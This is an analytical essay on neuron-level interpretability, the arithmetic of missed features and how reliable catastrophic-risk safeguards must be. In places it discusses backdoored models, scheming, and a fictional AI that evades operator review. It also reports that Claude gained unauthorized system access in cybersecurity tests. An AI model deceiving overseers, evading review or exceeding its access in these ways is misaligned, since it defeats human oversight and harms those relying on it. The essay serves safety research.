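He contrasts these figures with two from 2023. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and more modern models. But the standard for calling a neuron interpretable also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise comes from the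 tools, the models or the new standard.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages because they vary with the depth of the layer, with what counts as "one thing", and above all with how many weak activations the researcher includes. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, but its weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool also makes mistakes, such as listing some unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron. It analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says he included a single score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

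Even a small unexplained share is a large number of poles. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, according to its published configuration, so:

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

1,638,400 × 2 = 3,276,800 poles

2 percent of 3,276,800 = about 66,000 poles

4 percent of 3,276,800 = about 131,000 poles

If the estimates hold for the whole model, researchers still do not understand 66,000 to 131,000 of its poles. Most of these probably do something harmless. The other poles are not fully explained either, because a pole with one main function may have another that is rarely active.

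### Testing descriptions of neurons

A description of a neuron is more convincing if researchers can use it to predict what the neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the MLP in each layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

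Tigges and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2.0, this increase would lower the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 13.5 to about 12.8 percent. They conclude that neurons have most of their effect when strongly active, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

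But that average is a poor measure of rare mechanisms. If weak activations carried a mechanism that mattered on one passage in ten million, removing it would barely change the average loss.

The researchers then traced which earlier components made each neuron active and which later ones used its output. They grouped the results into "modes", each a distinct function of the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. This method depends less on someone's opinion of whether two texts are about the same thing, because it groups a neuron's activations by their role in the computation.

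Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways. First, another language model used a description to distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73 percent of the removal damage that such a replacement could repair. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

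The 95 percent figure comes from a fairly easy comparison. Telling a passage about the Titanic from random text is much easier than telling it from a passage about another ship, so a description that is too broad could still score well. The 73 percent figure is more informative because it measures whether the description can stand in for the neuron inside the model. On that test, more than a quarter of the repairable damage remains unrepaired.

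Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they represent more than one thing. Their appendix includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. A short description of this neuron could be right nearly every time and still leave out that mode. A rare mode may matter most when the aim is to rule out a dangerous mechanism.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these findings. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But researchers outside Goodfire had already found some support for using neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed in January that MLP neurons describe a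 model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. The team used this result to build a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

### Reading a neuron by its output

Most earlier work labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, also examines what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron contributes "John" to the output. An automated description based on the activating texts didn't mention the name.

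Shone and Dunlap tested three standard objections to studying neurons, the first being that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is a rate per case, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90 percent, which is a share of poles. A neuron could still be active on many different subjects, as the "John" neuron is.

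The second objection is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different parts of a model. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The third objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap did usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled the fact.

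Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the Jacobian lens. The lens is designed to capture only part of a model, so a low rate of mixing among the concepts it shows does not rule out mixing in the rest.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's tests and, unlike neurons, they need extra training. Changing how strongly neurons activated altered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

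Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in models before and after further training that gave the models hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. The comparison helped an auditor find what the training had added. They also tested models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the forgetting methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. In both cases the researchers knew which training to investigate, and for the hidden behaviours they had an earlier version of the model for comparison. An auditor looking for a dangerous mechanism that arose during a model's original training would have neither advantage.

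### Larger models use more neurons

All the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' paper come from one model. In inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), pseudonymous researchers repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they found how many of the most active neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

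Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
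|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person reading one neuron a minute would need about 200 days without a break to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses to produce a single token. AI agents could read them much faster, but their explanation would be just as long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be shorter than the thing it explains. This requirement becomes harder to meet as models grow, even if every neuron is readable.

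Part of the increase may come from the choice of threshold. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise is smaller in absolute terms and harder to stay within. This probably doesn't account for a twentyfold increase.

The inneratom-ai researchers also questioned the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320, or 7.8 percent, of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, but they had also kept every neuron in a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert, they had kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

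Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look very selective partly because the router sends them only a narrow range of tokens. In two such models, the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

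These measurements show how many neurons a model uses, but not whether those neurons are readable. The researchers plan to label neurons in a separate study to check Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

### How 90 percent and 0.01 percent can both be true

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the most advanced models. According to *Media Monitor*, he also objected that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Taken at face value, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000.

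Cammarata's and Hilton's figures measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of one open model's poles whose main job a researcher can recognise. Hilton's is an estimate of how much researchers understand of the inner workings as a whole, including attention modules and the connections between neurons. Inner workings have no standard unit, so Hilton's number is best read as a judgement of scale.

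A calculation for Qwen3-32B shows how much the choice of unit matters. Since each neuron adds its output to the residual stream, a neuron in one layer can directly affect any neuron in a later layer. There are 2,016 ways to choose two of the 64 layers, and each pair of layers allows 25,600 × 25,600 connections between neurons:

2,016 × 25,600 × 25,600 = about 1.3 trillion possible connections

Correctly describing all 1.6 million neurons would explain 100 percent of the model if only neurons counted. If connections counted too, and none of them were understood, it would explain about 0.0001 percent. The second figure is no better a measure of understanding than the first, because most of the connections are probably too weak to matter, and Hilton may have had something quite different in mind. But the gap between the figures shows that a high percentage of described neurons is weak evidence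 of how much of the whole computation anyone understands.

Cammarata and Hilton may also mean different things by understanding. Cammarata's percentage measures progress in labelling, while Hilton's seems closer to a measure of reproduction or prediction. A person can label 90 percent of a model's parts and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

Neel Nanda objects partly because he thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Nanda also told MIT Technology Review the work is interesting but does not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University went further, saying the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier.

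Potts's first complaint is weaker than it was in October. Goodfire's companion paper and Shone and Dunlap's experiments have since provided measurements that support the more modest claim that many neurons have a few recognisable functions. These measurements do less to answer the second complaint, because researchers who can read single neurons still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token.

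It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of them do.

Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far. In the replies that *Media Monitor* reports, he says the essay is not a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

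## Why might understanding 99.999 percent of features not be enough?

If researchers correctly described 99.999 percent of the features in a model with 34 million of them, 340 would still be missing or wrongly described. One of those 340 could be part of a dangerous mechanism. How likely that is depends on how many features matter for safety, whether errors are more common among them, and whether the danger lies in single features. The 99.999 percent figure is hypothetical, and 34 million is only the size of Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet.

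### What the percentage could count

A figure like 99.999 percent could refer to the share of features researchers have described correctly, the share of the model's performance their explanation reproduces, or the share of dangerous cases a check catches. These percentages can differ enormously for the same model. Suppose the 340 unexplained features are almost never active. An explanation without them would reproduce the model's performance on ordinary text nearly perfectly. But if a backdoor depends on one of them, a check that relies on the explanation could miss the backdoor every time.

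Most published figures of this kind concern a model's performance. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written debate between safety researchers, discussed how much of that performance an explanation has to reproduce. Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on causal scrubbing, suggested "many nines of reliability". Ryan Greenblatt put the threshold for large models at about 99 percent.

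Greenblatt compares GPT-4 with a very simple program that predicts each word from how common it is, or from the word before it. GPT-4 is far better than this program, but much weaker models achieve most of the same improvement. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, an explanation that reproduced less than 98 percent of GPT-4's improvement would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so it might leave out everything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-3.5 cannot. An explanation that reproduced 90 percent might cover only abilities that had never worried anyone.

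Nanda found this compelling but was not convinced that researchers need 99 percent. Nanda thought much of the difference between the two models came from a few crucial places where the stronger one gets the answer right. If so, researchers could in principle explain those places and leave much of the rest unexplained. Shlegeris proposed a test along these lines. Researchers would add an explanation derived from a large model to a small one and see whether the small model got 80 percent of the way to the large one's performance on tasks where the large one is much better. An explanation that covered only what both models can do would be less likely to pass.

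Nanda thinks enumerative safety, the plan to check every feature for danger, would need to cover something like 99.9 percent of features before anyone could be confident that a model was safe. In an online discussion in May 2025, Nanda asked whether ruling out deception would take an understanding of 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model. One participant used the figure of 99.999 percent, but for the reliability of monitoring a model's chain of thought. All these numbers are judgements about what would be enough, not measurements.

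There may be no single level of coverage that is enough. Shlegeris thought it more useful to ask how much evidence a given level of coverage provides that a model is safe. Greenblatt doubted that even successful interpretability would be more than ten times as likely to give a reassuring result for a safe model as for one hiding its aims. If someone first put the chance of hidden aims at 10 percent, evidence of that strength would lower it to about 1 percent.

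### The arithmetic of missed features

Applied to features, the argument against relying on 99.999 percent has four premises:

1. A large model has so many features that even this accuracy leaves some of them missing or wrongly described.
2. Some features matter for safety, in the sense that an error in one could hide a dangerous mechanism.
3. There is a real chance that the errors include at least one of these features.
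4. A single hidden mechanism could cause a catastrophe, so even a small chance of missing one is too high.

How small the chance would have to be depends on how often people use the model and how much harm one failure could do. The other premises are partly a matter of arithmetic. If a model has N features and researchers describe a share p of them correctly, then:

expected number of errors = N × (1 − p)

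For 34 million features:

at 99 percent: 34,000,000 × 0.01 = 340,000 errors

at 99.999 percent: 34,000,000 × 0.00001 = 340 errors

Most of these errors may have nothing to do with safety. Suppose that k features matter for safety, that every feature is equally likely to be wrong, and that errors are independent, so that an error in one feature makes an error in another no more likely. The chance of getting all k right is p multiplied by itself k times, which gives:

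chance of at least one error among the k features = 1 − pᵏ

The accuracy needed for a 99.9 percent chance of getting all of them right is:

p = 0.999^(1/k), or approximately 1 − 0.001/k

| Features that matter for safety | Chance of at least one error at 99.999 percent accuracy | Accuracy needed for a 99.9 percent chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 0.1 percent | 99.999 percent |
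| 1,000 | 1 percent | 99.9999 percent |
| 10,000 | 9.5 percent | 99.99999 percent |
| 100,000 | 63 percent | 99.999999 percent |

On these assumptions, 99.999 percent is just enough if 100 features matter. Each tenfold increase in the number of features that matter requires another nine in the percentage. A hundred thousand features is only 0.3 percent of 34 million.

Nobody knows how many features matter for safety. A model might have one feature for deception, or it might have thousands for different ways of misleading different people. Nanda expected deception to split into many smaller and subtler features that blend into the model's general understanding of people. The feature for San Francisco split in a similar way in the larger sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

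The total number of features is also uncertain, and it affects the percentage. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* repeats a point by Leo Gao, the lead researcher on OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, that a large enough SAE could learn a separate feature for every piece of data. Suppose researchers split common features into more specific ones, growing their list from 34 million to 68 million, and described all the new ones correctly. Their accuracy would rise from 99.999 to 99.9995 percent, but they would still misunderstand the same 340 features and would have learned nothing about the mechanisms they had missed.

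A feature may also have no single correct description. In the essay, Smith argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these features appeared to do something more specific on the texts where they were strongest. A researcher who labelled them from those texts alone would have missed their role in the grammar circuit. Whether that counts as an error depends on how the researcher plans to use the label.

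### Rare features and the long tail

The formula treats all features as equally likely to be wrong, but SAEs are much more likely to miss rare ones. That can make 99.999 percent far less reassuring. Suppose all 340 errors fall among the rarest 1 percent of features, which is 340,000 features. Accuracy within that group is then:

1 − 340 / 340,000 = 99.9 percent

In a model with 34 million features, understanding 99.999 percent of them leaves 340 errors, and the risk depends on where those errors fall. If they are spread evenly, the chance of at least one error among 1,000 features that matter for safety is 1 percent. If they all fall within a group of 340,000 features that includes those 1,000, the chance is 63 percent. If they all fall within a group of 3,400, accuracy in that group is only 90 percent, and ten safety features there are enough for a 65 percent chance of at least one error.

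Dangerous features may well be among the rare ones. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* presents work by Roger Grosse of Anthropic on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. (ASL-4 is a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy.) In one sketch, the developer watches for "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these activate more than a handful of times during use, the developer goes back to a weaker model. Grosse wrote that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

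Goldowsky-Dill points out in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* that such features are hard to find. Under the plan, developers can keep using a model only if it hardly ever activates them. But SAEs and similar methods generally learn only features that occur in the data, and automated labelling needs examples of a feature being active. Researchers therefore have the least data on the features that matter most.

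Researchers could try to make the features appear by studying the model before its safety training, showing it transcripts of harmful behaviour, instructing it to behave badly, or altering its activations until it does. Instructing it would require a model that will attempt something catastrophic on request, which developers do not want. Goldowsky-Dill notes that all these methods also assume that a feature found in the artificial setting will be the same one that is active when the model behaves badly on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to find this assumption likely, but would struggle to become highly confident in it.

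The same problem applies more widely to the long tail, the many things that are each uncommon but together make up a large part of the whole. Nanda thinks models contain some clean, understandable structure along with a messy long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but is not sure.

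Researchers could easily overlook rare features because even millions of them may account for little of a model's activity. Suppose the second most common feature appears half as often as the most common one, the third appears a third as often, and so on through all 34 million. The rarest 17 million would account for only about 4 percent of all activity, so an explanation could leave out half the model's features and still cover 96 percent of its activity. Real models need not follow this pattern exactly, but word frequencies in ordinary text come fairly close to it.

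When errors tend to occur together, the chance of having any error can be lower. If researchers always understood either all of 1,000 safety features or none of them, the chance of any error would be 0.001 percent, instead of about 1 percent if the errors were independent. But when researchers did fail, they would misunderstand all 1,000.

### Harmless parts that combine

Researchers could describe every feature correctly and still miss a danger that comes from how features act together, as in the model that Hubinger and colleagues trained to insert security flaws. Greenblatt argued more generally that even if researchers turned 100 percent of a model into a huge program whose parts each made sense, unforeseen interactions between the parts could still amount to scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing cooperative. Greenblatt made an exception for a program with a very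 clean internal organisation, but thought researchers were unlikely to get one.

There are far too many combinations to check one by one. Among 34 million features, the number of possible pairs is:

34,000,000 × 33,999,999 / 2 = about 578 trillion

Only a few hundred features are active on a given token, but 300 active features form about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million groups of three. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but researchers would need a way to tell which ones do, and a list of features does not provide it.

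Small effects can also add up. Each addition to a token's score multiplies its odds against the alternatives. If 200 active features each raise the odds of one answer over another by 2 percent, a researcher could reasonably dismiss any one of them as unimportant, but together they multiply the odds by 1.02^200, or about 52. Nanda raised a similar concern in 2025, saying that even understanding 99.9 percent of a model might mean having a very long list of rules of thumb, and that it was unclear what could emerge when many parts that make sense individually act together.

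*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) applies this idea to an imaginary AI trained to shut down any line of thought about deceiving its operators. The AI has also learned habits that help with all kinds of problems, such as looking for patterns in delays and restating hard problems in abstract terms. When operators hold up its longest requests to review them, it looks for the cause and then restates the situation as an abstract puzzle. Its training against deception doesn't apply to the puzzle, and the solution happens to be a way of getting requests past review. Each habit it used was harmless elsewhere, and training it to stop combining such habits would make it much less capable.

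Soares's story shows why a search for features labelled "deception" could fail even if every label were right. The same habits produce good work on one problem and deception on another, depending on which serves the AI's aims. Soares calls the details of the story unlikely, so it is not evidence about how often this would happen.

In a comment on the 2023 debate, Lucius Bushnaq described another way a correct list of features could mislead. His example is a model that draws animals. It turns each request into about fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the rest of the network draws whatever those quantities describe. An SAE trained on its activations would probably find features for giraffes and elephants, because those are what people ask for. The labels would all be accurate. But if someone set the fifty quantities to suitable values, the model would draw a unicorn,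 even if it had never seen one in training, and a researcher relying on the list of animals would have no reason to expect it.

A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the example suits a drawing program better than a language model. A language model can do a vast number of different tasks but does roughly one at a time, so a long list of features with only a few active may describe it reasonably well. An SAE also has a limited number of features, so it might represent the animals by their fifty shared quantities because it has too few to give each animal its own. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a tool, but it leaves open whether a description based on familiar inputs would predict what the model does on strange ones, where an unexpected danger would be most likely to appear.

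### Running only the understood part

In the May 2025 discussion, one participant proposed that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could build a new model from the understood parts and run that instead. They wouldn't need to search the other 0.1 percent, because any deceptive mechanism there would be left out. The participant hoped that the new model would still be capable enough to do research, or that researchers could use it as a trusted supervisor while they worked on explaining the rest.

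This would remove some kinds of error but not others. Suppose that researchers missed 170 of the 340 features and found but misunderstood the other 170. The new model would lack the missed features, so those could do no harm, but it would still contain the misunderstood ones. It would also keep any mechanism made from correctly labelled features that combine in an unexpected way.

Shlegeris agreed with the proposal in principle but replied that researchers are nowhere near able to carry it out. He wrote that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. Nanda's best example in the 2023 debate was a single attention component in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The component makes the model less likely to repeat a word already in the text. The explanation that it does only this recovered 77 percent of its effect,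 while a more specific explanation recovered 30 to 40 percent. Goodfire has since reported 73 percent for strongly active neurons in a much larger model, but on a different measure.

Removing even a small unexplained part of a model can also make it much less capable. Substituting OpenAI's SAE at one layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance as much as cutting its training compute by 90 percent. Discarding the unexplained part of every layer would probably reduce performance further. The resulting model might be safer, but it would have to compete with the original, which would be more capable and already available.

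Nanda objected that researchers may not understand the parts they keep as well as they think. Each feature in an SAE has an exact strength, which its label leaves out. Suppose the feature for London has a strength of 3.71 on one text and 3.72 on another. The label "this text is about London" fits both, but later parts of the network could treat the two values differently. The new model would then carry information that nobody had described. Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, such as one that required researchers to account for the exact strengths. A superintelligent model, meaning one far more capable than any human, might still hide something in parts that researchers believed they understood. Nanda thought the chance of this was probably above 0.1 percent, but was mainly worried that nobody knew how to reach such a high level of understanding.

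Removing parts of a model can also remove safeguards. Some components suppress others, as one in GPT-2 Small does with repeated words. If one of the removed features helped the model refuse dangerous requests, the new model could be more dangerous than the original. Developers could test for this, but they would then be relying on testing again to establish that the model was safe.

### When 99.999 percent would be enough

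Most errors would probably be harmless. A missing feature for an obscure village or an unusual spelling would matter only in strange circumstances, and even an error in a feature that matters for safety hides a danger only if the model has a dangerous mechanism there. Suppose that 100,000 features matter for safety, but that for only one in a thousand of them would an error conceal something the model really does. At 99.999 percent accuracy with independent errors, the chance of at least one error among the 100,000 is still 63 percent. The chance of an error that conceals a real danger is only about 0.1 percent:

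100,000 × 0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.001

A dangerous mechanism may also involve several features, any one of which would alert an auditor. Suppose it has three, each with a 1 percent chance of being missed. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all three is one in a million. But if the three are rare for the same reason, an SAE that misses one will probably miss the others, and the chance of missing the whole mechanism could be close to 1 percent.

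Researchers may not need to understand the whole model. Detecting one known kind of deception, for example, might require explaining only a tiny fraction of the network. Greenblatt considered whether researchers could explain more than 98 percent of just the parts relevant to safety, but expected this to be very hard without understanding the parts around them.

Goldowsky-Dill is more hopeful about features that are a problem only in certain contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman or bluffs in a game. Researchers could use such cases to find a feature for deception, then test whether it is also active when the model vouches for code it knows has a backdoor. Because the feature is fairly common in harmless settings, it is less likely to be among the 340 errors. In a reply, one of the people behind Anthropic's sketch suggested also looking for combinations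 of features. A warning sign might be that a feature for planning harm is active while features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

Understanding 99.999 percent of features could be enough for an auditor who has a short list of warning signs, knows that they also occur in ordinary text, and has checked that they still work when the model misbehaves. It offers much less protection against a rare mechanism that nobody has thought of, or one built from parts that look harmless. The chance of finding such a mechanism could be far below 99.999 percent, and describing another million common features would do little to raise it.

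## How reliable must a safeguard be when failure would be a catastrophe?

A safeguard that works 99.999 percent of the time fails once in 100,000 attempts. Those would be good odds if developers relied on it once, to check a single model before release, but if they used it a billion times a day, it would fail about 10,000 times a day. The reliability it needs depends on how often people use it, how much harm a failure would do, and whether anyone could repair the damage. When a failure would be catastrophic, the tolerable failure rate can be far too low for testing to confirm.

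### Harm, repair and the number of uses

Risk analysts often start by multiplying the probability of a failure by the harm it would do. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) contrasts this risk with an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, which would not justify the same analysis.

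Expected harm doesn't account for whether people could recover from a failure. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice once in ten million uses would give 100 bad answers a day at a billion uses a day, but its developers would probably hear about some of them and correct the model. Nobody could correct a powerful AI after permanently losing control of it. The chance of an irreversible failure therefore has to stay small over the whole period of use.

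That total chance grows with the number of uses. If each use has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the uses are independent, then over n uses:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Take a one-in-a-trillion chance per use and a billion uses a day:

n = 1 billion × 365 = 365 billion uses a year

np = 365 billion / 1 trillion = 0.365

1 − e^(−0.365) = about 31 percent a year

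Over ten years the chance would be 97 percent. To bring the yearly chance down to one in a thousand, developers would need a failure rate of about three in a quadrillion per use. The number of uses is realistic, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day.

The assumption that each use carries the same independent risk is less realistic. Most uses, such as a request for a recipe, could hardly cause a catastrophe. Failures may also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same parameters. A backdoor could stay inactive through 300 billion uses and then respond to a phrase that thousands of people copy from the same website. For a given average failure rate, clustering means that fewer years have any failures, but those years have more of them.

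### Standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors

Civil aviation has explicit limits on rare failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a failure to be more frequent if it does less harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft makers, gives these approximate upper limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
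| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last limit comes from dividing an overall safety goal among the kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety organisation, failures across all of an aircraft's systems should cause less than one accident per ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 such kinds of failure, each can happen at most once in a billion hours.

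Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 90 million hours, so a failure at the one-in-a-billion limit has about a 9 percent chance of happening even once. The FAA describes such a failure as one that nobody expects to see in the fleet's lifetime.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmarks for a reactor are a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe core damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release of radioactive material. The release benchmark is about 1.1 in a billion per hour, almost the same as the aviation limit. If the world had 400 reactors that each just met it, the chance of a large early release somewhere would be about 1 in 250 per year.

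A catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion per use would be far too high for a popular chatbot. At a billion uses a day, it would cause an average of one catastrophe a day. Regulators can accept that rate per flight hour in aviation because aircraft fly far fewer hours than a popular chatbot has uses, and because a crash usually kills at most a few hundred people. Investigators can then find the cause, and regulators can ground the other aircraft until engineers fix it.

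Aircraft engineers also know much more about what they are building. They often have failure rates for individual parts from years of service, and they can work out which combinations of failures would cause a crash. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because researchers do not yet know what many of its parts do or how they interact.

Another FAA rule carries over to AI more easily than the number does. Designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and ensure that its failure alone would not be catastrophic. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely, because the analysis is uncertain. For complex systems, it also looks at how engineers specified, built and checked them. An AI developer following the single-failure rule would assume that the model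 might be dangerous and limit what the model could do if it were.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose developers run n tests and see no failures. The true failure rate p may still be above zero, so statisticians ask how high it could be before a clean result would have been surprising. If they count anything with less than a 5 percent chance as surprising, the limit is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

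n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a safeguard passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a trillion uses takes about 3 trillion, which is more than eight years of testing at a billion tests a day.

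Software engineers faced this problem long before large AI models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but budgets for this kind of equipment rarely allowed more than ten copies.

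Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at data from six programs whose testers had repaired each fault as they found it. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. To meet the same ten-hour target while handling ten inputs a second, the program would have to fail on fewer than three inputs in a quadrillion. If the trend continued, it would reach that rate after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

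Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a person should believe after a long run without failures. In a simple version of the calculation, the person starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely. After n clean tests:

chance that the next m tests are also clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A system that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running for that long again. If it has been tested for 1,000 hours without failing, its chance of lasting another 1,000 is about one half, and its chance of lasting a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident that it will last a billion hours must base nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system works. Interpretability could in principle supply such knowledge for AI.

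In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability that engineers can claim on scientific grounds as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he shows that engineers can put a useful number on software reliability in at least one realistic case, though he doubts that this is practical in every case.

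AI developers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993 because they can run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

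Even if 481 million transcripts had contained no failures at all, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 6 in a billion. That is 6,000 times higher than one in a trillion. The search may also have missed some. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of the incidents but left out a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. If reviewers notice only a share d of the failures in front of them, the limit rises to:

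p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

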